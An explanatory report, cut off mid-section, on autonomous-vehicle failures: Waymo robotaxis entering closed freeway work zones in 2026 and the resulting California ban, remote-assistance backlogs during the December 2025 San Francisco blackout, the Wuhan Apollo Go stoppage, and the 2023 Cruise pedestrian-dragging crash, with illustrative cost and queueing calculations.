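Waymo's robotaxis drove into closed sections of freeway at least 24 times between April and November 2026, and California barred them from its freeways. A work zone is a stretch of road where crews have temporarily changed the layout or rules for construction or repair. Crews usually schedule freeway construction well ahead and mark it with signs, cones and flashing arrows, so work zones should be among the easier surprises for a robotaxi, unlike flash floods, which arrive with little notice.

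The first known case was in Phoenix on 11 April, and five more followed there on 19 April. Each time, the car failed to recognise a ramp-closure sign and drove past it into a pre-planned construction zone. Waymo reported this in a defect report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). A company safety committee began reviewing the events on 20 April. It restricted freeway driving until Waymo had made operational changes, including "improved awareness and response to freeway closures".

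On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into freeway lanes with active construction. One couple said their Waymo sped through a construction zone with police following, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and its safety board decided on a recall on 8 June. The recall covered 3,871 fifth-generation driving systems, which were all the systems capable of driverless freeway trips.

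In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Koopman points out that Waymo took no apparent action after the first Phoenix entry, and that its April changes did not prevent the May entries. But the Phoenix and Bay Area entries were different. A good list of planned closures could have kept the Phoenix cars off those ramps. The Bay Area cars drove through a row of cones from the adjacent lane, and Waymo gave a second possible cause for those entries.

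### Two causes in one calculation

Waymo wrote that its software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had been "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both. Koopman takes this to mean that cars used the closed road to get round backed-up traffic, for example.

Waymo has not published how its planning software weighs risks, but a small example with invented figures shows how either cause can put a car in the wrong lane. Suppose the planner gives each option a cost and picks the cheapest. In the open lane, traffic ahead is braking hard and a truck is close behind, so the planner estimates a 0.4% chance of a collision. If a collision costs 1,000 points, that risk costs 4, and one point for delay brings the total to 5. The lane beyond the cones looks empty, so the planner puts its collision risk at 0.05%, or 0.5 points. Driving in a closed lane also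 carries a penalty C, which the planner multiplies by p, the probability that the lane really is closed. The car crosses the cones if

0.5 + p × C < 5

With a penalty of 20, a car that estimates a 100% chance of a closure gets a total of 20.5 and stays where it is. If it estimates only a 10% chance, the total is 2.5 and it crosses because it has failed to recognise the zone. If it estimates a 100% chance but the penalty is only 3, the total is 3.5 and it crosses because the penalty is too low. The two causes can also combine. With an estimate of 50% and a penalty of 8, the total is 4.5 and the car crosses.

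Raising the penalty for entering a closed lane helps only up to a point. If the estimated chance of a collision in the open lane rose to 2.5%, staying there would carry a penalty of 26, so a car with a penalty of 20 for entering the closed lane would move into it even if it was certain the lane was closed. An absolute ban on closed lanes would prevent this, but police sometimes wave traffic into a closed lane, and a car that mistook its own lane for a closed one might stop in front of a truck. A better rule would let the car cross the cones only to avoid an imminent collision, and then make it slow down and leave the closed lane.

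The 0.05% is probably the least reliable figure in the example. A planner that looks a few seconds ahead will miss a crew working half a kilometre beyond the first cones, which is 17 seconds away at 65 mph. Until then, the closed lane may be the emptiest on the freeway because other drivers have obeyed the cones and squeezed into the open lane, which makes that lane look riskier. A work zone can therefore distort the risk estimates for both lanes in favour of crossing into the closed one.

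The same calculation could keep a car in the closed lane once it is there. To leave, the car has to find a gap between cones and merge into slow, dense traffic, while the road straight ahead still looks clear.

### Why cones are hard to read

In a work zone the stored map is wrong, and the software often has only seconds to overturn it.

Suppose the map and past experience give a 0.1% chance that a lane is closed, and the car then detects one cone near the lane line. It would detect a cone there 50% of the time if the lane were closed, since traffic hides many of them, and 0.2% of the time if the lane were open, because crews leave cones behind and cars knock them about. The chance of a closure therefore rises to 20%. In the cost example, a car with a penalty of 20 stays out of the lane only when that chance is above 22.5%, so one cone is not quite enough. If the car then detects a second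 cone in line with the first, and this is ten times as likely when the lane is closed as when it is open, the chance rises to 71%.

The US manual on road signs and markings advises crews to space cones along a closed lane no more than two feet apart for every mph of the speed limit. At 65 mph that allows gaps of 130 feet (40 metres), or half that where the lane tapers off. States can require closer spacing, but a car less than five metres long will usually fit through easily. Human drivers stay out because they know the row of cones marks a closed lane, but software that only avoids solid objects would detect plenty of room to drive through.

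Lane markings may add to the confusion, because traces of old lines can shine more brightly than the newly painted or taped ones in rain or low sun. The open lane may also be to the left or the right of the cones, and sometimes traffic runs on both sides. In a moving operation, such as line painting, a truck with a flashing arrow travels with the crew, so the closure has no fixed beginning.

A system can therefore detect every cone correctly and still identify the wrong lane as open. The mistake is in interpreting how the objects relate to each other, as in Koopman's example of the person, the pole and the stop sign.

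### Training models on work zones

Public driving datasets contain few work zones, so Anurag Ghosh and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built a dataset of them, ROADWork, which they presented at a computer-vision conference in 2025. They gathered images and video from 18 US cities and labelled the workers, cones, barriers and signs. They also wrote descriptions of the scenes and used the video to reconstruct drivable paths through the zones.

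Ghosh and colleagues found that general-purpose detectors, which search for any object a user names in words, did badly on work-zone equipment. Detectors they trained further on ROADWork scored 32.2 points higher on average precision, a 0-to-100 measure of how well a detector finds the right objects without false alarms. The software also read signs better when it first located and enlarged each one.

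The researchers then tested whether a model could predict where to drive. With information about the work-zone objects, 53.6% of its predicted goals were within half a degree of the correct direction, about 10 percentage points more than without it. For whole paths the figure was 75.3%, a gain of about 8 points. Half a degree is 44 centimetres at a distance of 50 metres, so many of the misses may have been harmless in a lane 3.7 metres wide. But an error of under a metre can put a path on the wrong side of a cone, and the angular score doesn't distinguish that from a harmless miss of the same size.

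Later in 2025, in *Work Zones challenge VLM Trajectory Planning*, Yifan Liao and colleagues asked vision-language models to plan a car's path through work zones. Mainstream models failed to produce a correct path in 68% of cases. The researchers sorted the failures into eight common patterns, turned past failures into rules and short programs, and had their system retrieve the rules and programs that best matched each new scene. In tests on ROADWork, the system's paths were, on average, about a third as far from the correct paths as those of the unaided models. Each plan took 0.58 seconds, during which a car at 65 mph travels 17 metres. The researchers tried the method on a real vehicle in 15 work-zone scenarios.

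Neither project tested Waymo's software, which also uses lidar. The models that Liao and colleagues used are more than a year old, so the 68% is a poor guide to how current models would perform. Examples of work zones helped a great deal in both projects, which is a more lasting finding and suggests that much of the difficulty comes from a lack of knowledge. A system may still fail on a layout unlike any in the examples, and retrieving an old failure helps only if the new scene resembles it.

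### What a list of closures can prevent

A car does not need to interpret a work zone that its route avoids. Many road agencies publish their closures online, and the US Department of Transportation has led the work on a common format for them, the Work Zone Data Exchange. Each record gives the affected stretch of road as a series of coordinates, with start and end times and the general effect on traffic. It can optionally list the status of each lane.

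These feeds often record only what an agency planned. A crew may start early, finish late or move the cones during the night, so the format has fields to show whether anyone has verified the times and positions. It also allows connected equipment, such as an arrow board with a satellite receiver, to report its own location. But agencies take part voluntarily and don't all supply the same detail, and an emergency closure after a crash may be over before it appears in any feed.

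For a robotaxi, a false entry in the feed is much less harmful than a missing one. The car takes a slower route if the feed lists a closure that the crew has cancelled, but it may reach an unlisted closure at 65 mph with a map that shows an open lane. An operator should therefore avoid any stretch that the feed lists as closed, but should never treat the lack of an entry as evidence that the road is open.

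Waymo's June remedy included operational changes to better identify planned construction zones and keep cars out of them. The company did not name its data sources. These changes address the Phoenix entries most directly, because those closures were planned. In the Bay Area, cars would still have needed to respond correctly to the cones in front of them whenever the data was late or wrong.

### The return to freeways and the California ban

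Waymo began installing the new software on 16 June and returned to freeways on 25 June. By 29 June, every car capable of driverless operation had the update. According to the amended report that NHTSA published, the software was better at recognising freeway construction zones and prioritised them more appropriately over other hazards. It also slowed the car when it detected that the car might be in such a zone. Remote assistance staff could do more to help a car that had entered one.

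Waymo's next recall filing lists eight more cases of its cars entering closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 6 November, the company updated its software again to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes" (filing quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Three days later, three cars drove into freeway lanes closed off with cones. These are almost certainly the three that, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

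The next day another Waymo encountered a traffic break, in which a patrol car slows all the traffic behind it, often so crews can clear something from the road. Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* that the robotaxi tried to pass the Highway Patrol vehicle. The robotaxi drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked it, according to Rivers.

A traffic break would not normally appear on a map or in a closure feed, and no cones mark it. The closed area is whatever stretch of road lies ahead of a moving police car. Waymo has not disclosed what its software detected or why the robotaxi used the shoulder. The software may have classified the patrol car as a slow or erratic vehicle to get past, which would be another case of avoiding a hazard by breaking a rule. The June update had improved the response to emergency vehicles, but only "when the AV detects that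 it may be in a construction zone", so it might not have applied on an ordinary stretch of freeway.

On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, changed Waymo's permit to bar it from freeways. The DMV told KQED that the ban would last until Waymo showed that it had taken effective corrective action. Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide, although the order covered only California. It had offered freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

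Waymo filed the second closed-lane recall, 26E086, on 19 November, along with a separate recall over police directing traffic by hand. According to Rivers, the closed-lane recall covered 4,488 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation systems, apparently the whole fleet. As an interim remedy, Waymo kept all of them off freeways, and at the end of November it was still working on a permanent one.

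### How dangerous the entries were

DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman said that Waymo's driverless freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering active construction zones with workers and equipment. Waymo's main reply is that nobody was hurt. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reported no collisions or injuries from the 13 spring entries. Waymo said the same of the autumn entries, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

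Both statements can be true, because 24 entries are too few to show that the risk is low. If one entry in 20 led to a collision, there would still be about a 29% chance of no collisions in 24 entries. Even at one in ten, the chance would be 8%. These figures assume that the entries are independent. Several cars passing the same crew on the same night are weaker evidence than the same number of entries at different sites.

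A robotaxi that enters a closed freeway lane could kill people working there. Workers turn their backs to traffic because they rely on the closure. At 65 mph, a car with a half-second reaction time needs about 76 metres to stop on dry asphalt, and a person on foot rarely survives being hit near that speed.

Human drivers enter work zones too. Nearly 900 people died in US work-zone crashes in 2023, most of them drivers and passengers. A fair comparison would require knowing how often human drivers enter closed lanes per mile driven, but there is no good national count because intrusions that hit nothing usually go unrecorded. Rivers cites Waymo's claim of 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but that average mostly reflects ordinary driving, so it doesn't show whether Waymo is better or worse than people at avoiding closed lanes.

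The ban will also push some passengers onto city streets, which generally have more deaths per mile than freeways, and lead others to choose a human driver. Even so, the DMV's decision was reasonable. Waymo had already recalled the cars, updated all of them and gone back to freeways, but the cars were again entering places where people stood in the road. The 6 November update had failed within three days, so the regulator had little reason to trust another quick change.

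### Why the June remedy did not hold

The record shows that every car had the June update months before the October entries, so unfinished installation can't explain the failure. It also shows that recognition was still a problem. Wilkins quotes the November filing as describing cars "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. Waymo has not publicly explained why the earlier fix was insufficient.

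Under the June remedy, the car would slow down, and respond better to emergency vehicles, when it detected that it might be in a construction zone. This wording suggests one possible explanation, which is that both protections depended on the same recognition that had failed in the first place. In the earlier example, a much larger penalty for entering a closed lane does little if the software puts p, the chance of a closure, near zero. If p is 1%, a penalty of 400 adds only 4 points, and the car still crosses.

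Another possible explanation is that the update worked on closures like those of April and May but not on the ones the cars met in the autumn. Developers can replay the 13 spring entries until the new software handles all of them and still not know how it will handle a different layout. The November recall is also worded more broadly, referring to closed freeway lanes, whereas the June recall referred to construction zones. The change may reflect a wider range of situations or more careful drafting.

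New hardware could have contributed. The June recall left out cars that could not drive on freeways without a driver, and its remedy was for fifth-generation systems. According to Wilkins, the autumn entries involved both fifth- and sixth-generation systems. If so, Waymo may have had less experience using some of the cars' sensors in freeway work zones. This explanation is weaker because the fifth-generation cars failed too.

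The software may have improved while the number of entries stayed high. Waymo reported 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. Its fleet grew between the two periods, and it restricted freeway driving for part of the spring. If the cars passed four times as many closures in the autumn but were a quarter as likely to enter each one, the total would have stayed about the same. It is also unclear whether the cars made no entries between late June and the end of September, or whether the filing's count starts in October.

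Waymo seems to have been slow to use one car's mistake to prevent others on the same day. Fifteen of the 24 entries happened on three dates: five on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November. If the cars on each date entered the same closure, and the first had immediately warned the rest, Waymo could have avoided up to 12 entries, half the total. The number could be lower because some cars may have entered almost together, and a car that has not recognised a closure cannot report it. Remote staff could warn the other cars instead, but they do not monitor cars continuously.

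To judge the next remedy, the DMV needs to know how many closed lanes Waymo's cars entered and how many they reached but stayed out of. Waymo should be able to estimate both numbers by comparing its driving logs with road agencies' closure records. It has published neither that comparison nor the total number of closures its cars encountered.

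## Dark traffic lights: the San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a power substation blacked out nearly a third of San Francisco. Dark traffic lights are one of the easier surprises to plan for, because drivers in California must treat them as four-way stops. Waymo designed its robotaxis to do the same. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But some first stopped and sent confirmation requests to remote assistance staff. The requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and waiting cars blocked junctions, public transport and emergency vehicles.

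The first signals went dark at about noon. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid robotaxi rides in the state, that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. The cars had no notable trouble in the first few hours. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began calling some of them back to their depots, only because its own buildings had lost power. Requests for confirmation rose well above normal at about 5 p.m. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed them the next day in most of the city.

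Sunset was at about 4:55 p.m., so darkness may have contributed to the surge, though Waymo has not said so. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo product director Chinmay Jain told a city hearing on 2 March 2026 that another reason for the late suspension was that the power company's estimates of when the lights would come back had been too optimistic.

City officials noticed problems earlier than Waymo did. Mary Ellen Carroll, head of the city's Department of Emergency Management, told the hearing that trouble with the cars began almost immediately. At about 2:20 p.m., firefighters arriving at the burning substation found a Waymo in the way. The backlog did not build up until about 5 p.m., so it can't be the reason that car was in the way.

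### What the stoppage count measures

The CPUC counts a stoppage when a car stands still for at least 120 seconds and cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo logged 1,593 stoppages in the affected area, an average of nearly two for each of the 829 cars. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, but people had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. SFCTA's summary of the hearing mistakenly gives the number of stoppages as the number of stalled robotaxis, which it puts at more than 1,500.

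Waymo wrote that these stops may include cars held up by congestion or other drivers rather than by dark signals, and that only an expert review of each stop could show whether the car needed help. Even if every stop had been at a dark signal, fewer than a quarter of the 7,000 crossings would have involved a stop.

The 96% is only partly reassuring, because a car that drove on after three minutes counts the same as one that drove on after 40 minutes. Waymo has not published how long the stops lasted. If every stop had lasted two minutes, the cars would have stood still for a total of 53 hours. At 20 minutes each, the total would be 531 hours.

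### Ambulances, fire crews and the hotline

San Francisco's transport agency worked with the emergency, fire and police departments to reconstruct the day from their own records. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the incident reports mentioned more than one car. Seven described Waymos blocking public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. The true numbers are probably higher, because staff had to put more urgent work ahead of writing reports.

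At 5:14 p.m. dispatchers sent an ambulance to an address near Natoma and 7th Streets, and a disabled Waymo stopped it on the way. Staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders at 5:28 and again at 5:55. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. At 5:32 p.m. the fire department sent crews to a building fire off Grant Avenue. The first crew arrived within four minutes, but a Waymo blocked another. The city had already sent robotaxi companies two messages telling them to avoid the area. A dispatcher called the hotline at 5:43 and was still on hold ten minutes later.

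Dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline between roughly 3 and 8 p.m. and spent two hours and 36 minutes on them, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. That day, 911 operators took 3,978 calls, compared with an average of 2,785. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's leadership himself and got through quickly.

Dispatchers had similar trouble with the hotline on 8 June 2025, when they spent 38 minutes on five calls without an effective response, until the mayor sent a text message. Waymo told regulators that the December outage was a "novel challenge" for its fleet, but the city had already found the weakness in the hotline in June.

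Fire crews can try to direct a stopped robotaxi with hand signals. If that fails, they talk to the company's staff through the car's outside speaker. If the staff can't get the car moving, they can release it for a firefighter to drive. Every step after the hand signals depends on reaching a company whose staff were already overloaded during the power cut. Waymo acknowledged at the hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers on the hotline.

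### How the backlog builds

Waymo has not published how many requests its staff received or how fast they answered, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose ten agents each need about a minute per request, so together they can answer 10 a minute. On an ordinary evening the cars send an average of 6 requests a minute, independently of one another, so the hourly total averages 360 and seldom falls outside 320 to 400. The standard queueing formula then gives an average wait of under two seconds, with nine in ten requests reaching an agent at once, so ten agents seem to be enough.

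A power cut then raises the rate to 14 requests a minute for an hour. The backlog grows by 14 − 10 = 4 a minute and reaches 240, so a car that asks for help at the end of the hour waits 240/10 = 24 minutes. The requests are no longer independent, because the power cut makes many cars ask at once. If they were still independent, an hour with 840 requests would be about 25 standard deviations above the average and would practically never happen. An operator that plans only for chance variation would therefore see no reason to hire more agents.

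The backlog also lasts longer than the surge. If requests fall back to 6 a minute, agents reduce the backlog by 4 a minute and clear it in another hour. If requests fall only to 9 a minute, agents need four hours. The backlog may help explain why the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended rides. Waymo let passengers finish the trips they had started, and cars already on the street still had to cross dark junctions to reach a depot or a parking space.

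The size of the fleet limits how long the queue can get, because a waiting car sends no new requests. If the 14 requests a minute come from 800 moving cars, the queue stops growing once about 230 cars, more than a quarter of the fleet, are stopped and waiting, because the other 570 send only 10 requests a minute.

Stopped cars also generate more requests by blocking each other. If every ten requests led to three more from cars stuck behind, and those led to more at the same rate, 14 requests a minute would become 14/(1 − 0.3) = 20, and the backlog would grow by 10 a minute instead of 4. Bryant Walker Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in pictures of the outage. He points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that staff may then have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. An agent who spends a minute on the third car in a line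 has wasted it if the first car is still waiting for help.

Smith suspected that companies in the industry have poor systems for sorting and assigning requests, and that this could lengthen delays beyond what the staff shortage alone would cause. In the example, a car blocking an ambulance would wait 24 minutes if agents handled requests in order of arrival, but could get an answer almost at once if they handled its request first. This doesn't change the total amount of work, so it helps most when a few cars are causing most of the harm.

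### Why so many cars hesitated at once

On a normal day, it is sensible for a car to ask for confirmation at a signal that looks dark. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one signal in 1,000 is dark. The software detects no light at 99% of dark signals, but also at 0.5% of working ones, because glare or a truck hides them. When it detects no light, the chance that the signal is really dark is 0.00099/(0.00099 + 0.004995), or about 17%. If the car drove on as if at a four-way stop, the signal would usually be working and might be red.

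In a district where 90% of the signals have lost power, the same calculation gives more than 99.9%. The camera image is identical, but the car now has little reason to send a request. The software therefore needs data on whether there is a blackout. Waymo's cars had been detecting dark signals since noon, so their combined data contained strong evidence of a blackout about five hours before the requests surged.

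As in the floods, identical software makes the problem worse. Suppose each of five human drivers at a dark junction has a 20% chance of freezing. If they decide independently, all five will freeze about once in 3,000 times. Five robotaxis with the same software and nearly the same view might all freeze together 20% of the time. A Mission District resident told Fortune that five Waymos were crowding the junction outside his apartment, and that his Uber driver had to swerve through them to pick him up.

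The blackout also disrupted several of Waymo's backups at once. It cut power to the company's facilities, slowed traffic on the streets that retrieval crews had to use and gave emergency services more work. The fire department received 801 calls in 24 hours, 58% more than average. A safety plan that relies on firefighters to move stranded cars works only if they have time to spare, which is least likely in a disaster.

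### Three explanations

Koopman told Fortune that Waymo's problems during the outage were an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. Waymo could not handle so many cars needing help at once, and he thought it should have suspended service as soon as they began having trouble. He asked what would have happened in an earthquake, with thousands of robotaxis blocking the road.

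He is right about the timing. Waymo was already calling cars in at 3 p.m. for its own reasons, and each car it had parked by 5 p.m. would have meant one fewer requesting help in the dark. But the software and the management are hard to separate here, because the software's rule for when to request help determined how much work the staff had.

Waymo's explanation focuses on that rule. The company wrote that it had introduced confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment and was now adapting them to its current scale. This explanation is plausible. If each car requested help once an hour in a blackout, 50 cars would send fewer than one request a minute and 800 would send more than 13. The explanation is also largely compatible with Koopman's view, since managers are responsible for noticing when a growing fleet has outgrown its procedures.

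Smith objects to where the cars waited. He argues that a car that pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, has not reached a minimal risk condition, although the standard that defines the term leaves room for dispute. This is the most useful of the three criticisms for software designers, because it applies even when staff answer promptly. How safe it is to stop depends on how many other cars have stopped, since one car waiting two minutes at a junction is a nuisance but dozens can close a district to ambulances.

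A time limit on waiting for an answer would help with part of this. When the limit ran out, the car could get out of the way, for example by turning right and parking. Having it cross the junction without an answer makes little sense if it needed one. In heavy congestion there may be nowhere to go, so the car would have to decide early.

### What Waymo changed and what it kept confidential

Waymo now has an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out for the whole fleet, so that cars there send fewer requests. In the queue example, the blackout added 8 requests a minute. If the regional mark removed three-quarters of those, the total would be 8 a minute, which ten agents could handle. This is better than hiring alone because it keeps working as the fleet grows.

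Power companies restore electricity street by street, so the regional mark could remain after the power is back in some places. Every car there would then be over 99.9% confident that an undetected light was dead, when the true probability had gone back to 17%. Waymo has not described how it decides when to remove the mark.

Waymo also set up a triage system for operational problems and gave its hotline dispatchers more training. Sam Cooper, who manages its incident response programme, admitted that the company "did not perform well" on communication in December. Waymo now keeps a line open for large events, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

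Waymo had trained more than 25,000 first responders by the time of the outage and promised to update that training. The updated training will help when a car is already in the way, but it also leaves more of the work to the city. Carroll told the hearing that her colleagues had become "a default roadside assistance" for the cars. According to city records, responders moved stranded cars in at least four incidents, whereas Waymo knew of two. In March, Waymo and the city agreed that the company relied too much on first responders.

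Waymo has been reluctant to release figures. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reports that the company's representative, citing trade secrets, declined to give the number of stalled cars or a timeline at a CPUC conference on 9 January. Three weeks later Waymo volunteered that 1,593 cars had stalled. At the March hearing it still would not disclose how long the cars had blocked traffic, the ratio of remote staff to cars or when it would have more capacity. The durations matter more than the ratio, which can be estimated from Waymo's national figures, because they would show whether the typical stop was a brief delay or a long blockage.

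San Francisco asked the CPUC to require emergency plans that grow with each company's fleet, and to have companies test those plans in exercises with the city. It also wants the number, length and location of stoppages made public. Waymo told the commission, in answer to its questions, that the outage raised no safety or reliability issue for the new rules to address, and it opposed any required response time for customer support. The city has the stronger case. Waymo can fix the dark-signal problem without publishing data, but a fire department can't plan routes around stranded cars unless it knows where they tend to block the road and for how long.

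The commission has been slow to take up the question. *Track 1A Decision*, a September proposal by commission member Baker (2026), covers permits, airports and new kinds of vehicle, but its list of issues includes neither the December stoppages nor disaster planning. It has no legal effect unless the commission votes for it. No regulator appears to have published a finding on what caused the stoppages.

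### The Fourth of July and Wuhan

On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos got stuck in San Francisco's Presidio district as crowds left a fireworks display. Some ran out of power, and tow trucks had to remove cars that had stood idle for too long, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Waymo blamed extreme congestion. Many people in the area lost mobile phone service, and Koopman pointed out that a car without communications can't get help. Even with a working connection, he said, a few dozen assistants could not free 100 cars at once.

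A blackout alert or a regional mark for dark signals would not have helped much that night. Waymo had fixed one cause of mass requests for help, but the cars got stuck for a different reason. A more general remedy would be for the company to send no more cars into an area than it could get out if they all needed help.

Lurie wrote to California's transportation secretary about both events. He cited reports that the manual overrides for public safety staff "did not work as designed" on 4 July, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). If so, crews had lost their last way to move a car whose operator they couldn't reach. He asked for overrides that work and for proof that companies can handle large incidents. Waymo agreed with him to pause service before the storm of 23 November, according to St. Clair (2026), in *SF mayor says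 Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*, but companies can't pause ahead of a substation fire because it happens without warning.

The largest comparable stoppage of 2026 was in Wuhan, China. At least 100 Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the technology company Baidu, stopped on the city's roads on 31 March, a traffic police officer said in a video cited by Reuters (2026). Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. and suspected a system failure, according to Caixin Global (2026). Some cars stopped on elevated roads and trapped passengers for up to two hours, Gioino (2026) reported. Police said no one was hurt.

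*萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk" response that stopped them where they were. It also reports several rear-end collisions. If this account is right, the Wuhan failure was more basic than the one in San Francisco. Waymo's staff could still respond, but too slowly, and more agents would have shortened the wait. More agents would not have helped in Wuhan, because the cars had lost their connection and would have needed to leave the elevated road and park on their own.

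The news site reported that the emergency button brought some passengers no effective help. Another passenger who pressed it reached customer service within seconds, learned of a network fault and got out, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Getting out is reasonable on a quiet street but dangerous on an elevated road with traffic coming from behind.

Baidu suspended the whole Wuhan service the next day. China stopped issuing new robotaxi authorisations a few weeks later and had resumed by late July (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*). In August, Apollo Go cars began taking passengers again in some of Wuhan's outer districts, away from the busiest roads. By early September, Baidu had not published the cause of the failure or what it had changed.

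## When another driver does something no one expects

On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi in San Francisco did harm by moving after it had stopped, unlike the robotaxis stranded there and in Wuhan, which caused trouble by stopping in the road. The empty car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). At about 9:29 p.m., a Nissan driver hit a woman in a crosswalk, throwing her into the next lane, and fled. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

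Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) filed Exponent's analysis with California regulators, with many passages blacked out. Koopman (2024) combined the timings scattered through it into one sequence in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. In the table, time zero is the moment the robotaxi touched the woman.

| Seconds | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
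| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocks her way | 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 6.6 metres ahead of it | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software orders braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
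| 0 | The robotaxi hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over | up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | It stops for good | 0 |

### Whether the car could have missed her

The woman landed in the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before contact. Exponent calculated that the car would have stopped in time if its software had ordered braking by then, but the order came 0.53 seconds later. No software responds instantly, so a car that waited for her to land would probably still have hit her, but at a lower speed. To miss her, the robotaxi had to respond to what was happening in the next lane.

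The software had been tracking the woman for more than half a minute, and 4.8 seconds before contact its forecasts for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. But it checked those forecasts only for conflicts with the robotaxi's own path, so it did not account for the possibility that the Nissan would hit her or for where she would go next.

The robotaxi was also going faster than it needed to. Koopman points out that it accelerated the whole time she was crossing its lane, because its software predicted, correctly, that she would be out of the way before it arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and she was still in the crosswalk after she left the robotaxi's lane. If the car had held its speed at 13.5 mph from then on, it would have been roughly 13 metres from her when she landed, instead of 6.6, judging by the published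 speeds. It would have travelled about 3 metres during the same half-second delay. It would then have needed less than 6.6 metres to stop, since Exponent found that distance sufficient from 18.4 mph, so it would have stopped at least 3 metres short of her.

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. It allowed 2 to 3 seconds for a driver to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake to a stop, for a total of 3.1 to 4.2 seconds. The Nissan hit her only 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. But the result depends on which event alarms the driver. A driver who became alarmed when she stopped in front of the moving Nissan, 4.7 seconds before the robotaxi hit her, would have stopped with 0.5 to 1.6 seconds to spare.

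A human reaction time is also a lenient standard for a computer. Exponent's summary says the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. But the firm's own figure of 0.78 seconds would have left the software 2.1 seconds to respond, which is hard to reconcile with that claim. The evidence favours Koopman's view that the car could have avoided her.

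### How the software lost track of her

Tracking software has to match each detection in a new scan to an object, usually by predicting where each object should be and searching nearby. The woman was moving at 2.6 mph when the Nissan hit her, or about 12 centimetres every tenth of a second. At the Nissan's speed she would have moved nearly a metre in that time. She was also tumbling over its bonnet and roof, so she no longer had the outline of someone walking. This may be why the software began to lose track of her within a second of the impact. It last identified her as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before contact. The car braked only because it detected an unidentified object in the road ahead.

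In the last moments, the robotaxi's body hid most of her from the lidar sensors that the collision software relied on. Only a raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, remained in view, so the software placed her beside the car when she was in front of it.

Koopman writes that the car behaved as if it had forgotten a person whom another vehicle had just hit a few feet away. Cruise staff used terms such as "insane hypothetical" when they discussed tracking someone through such an impact. Tracking her exact position would have been difficult, but the software needed only to keep a record that a person nearby had vanished and that the car had then hit something.

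Crashes that spill into the next lane are also less unusual than they sound. In July 2026 a car hit a pedestrian in Los Angeles, crossed the double yellow lines and struck a Waymo coming the other way, according to The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*.

### Why pulling over caused more harm

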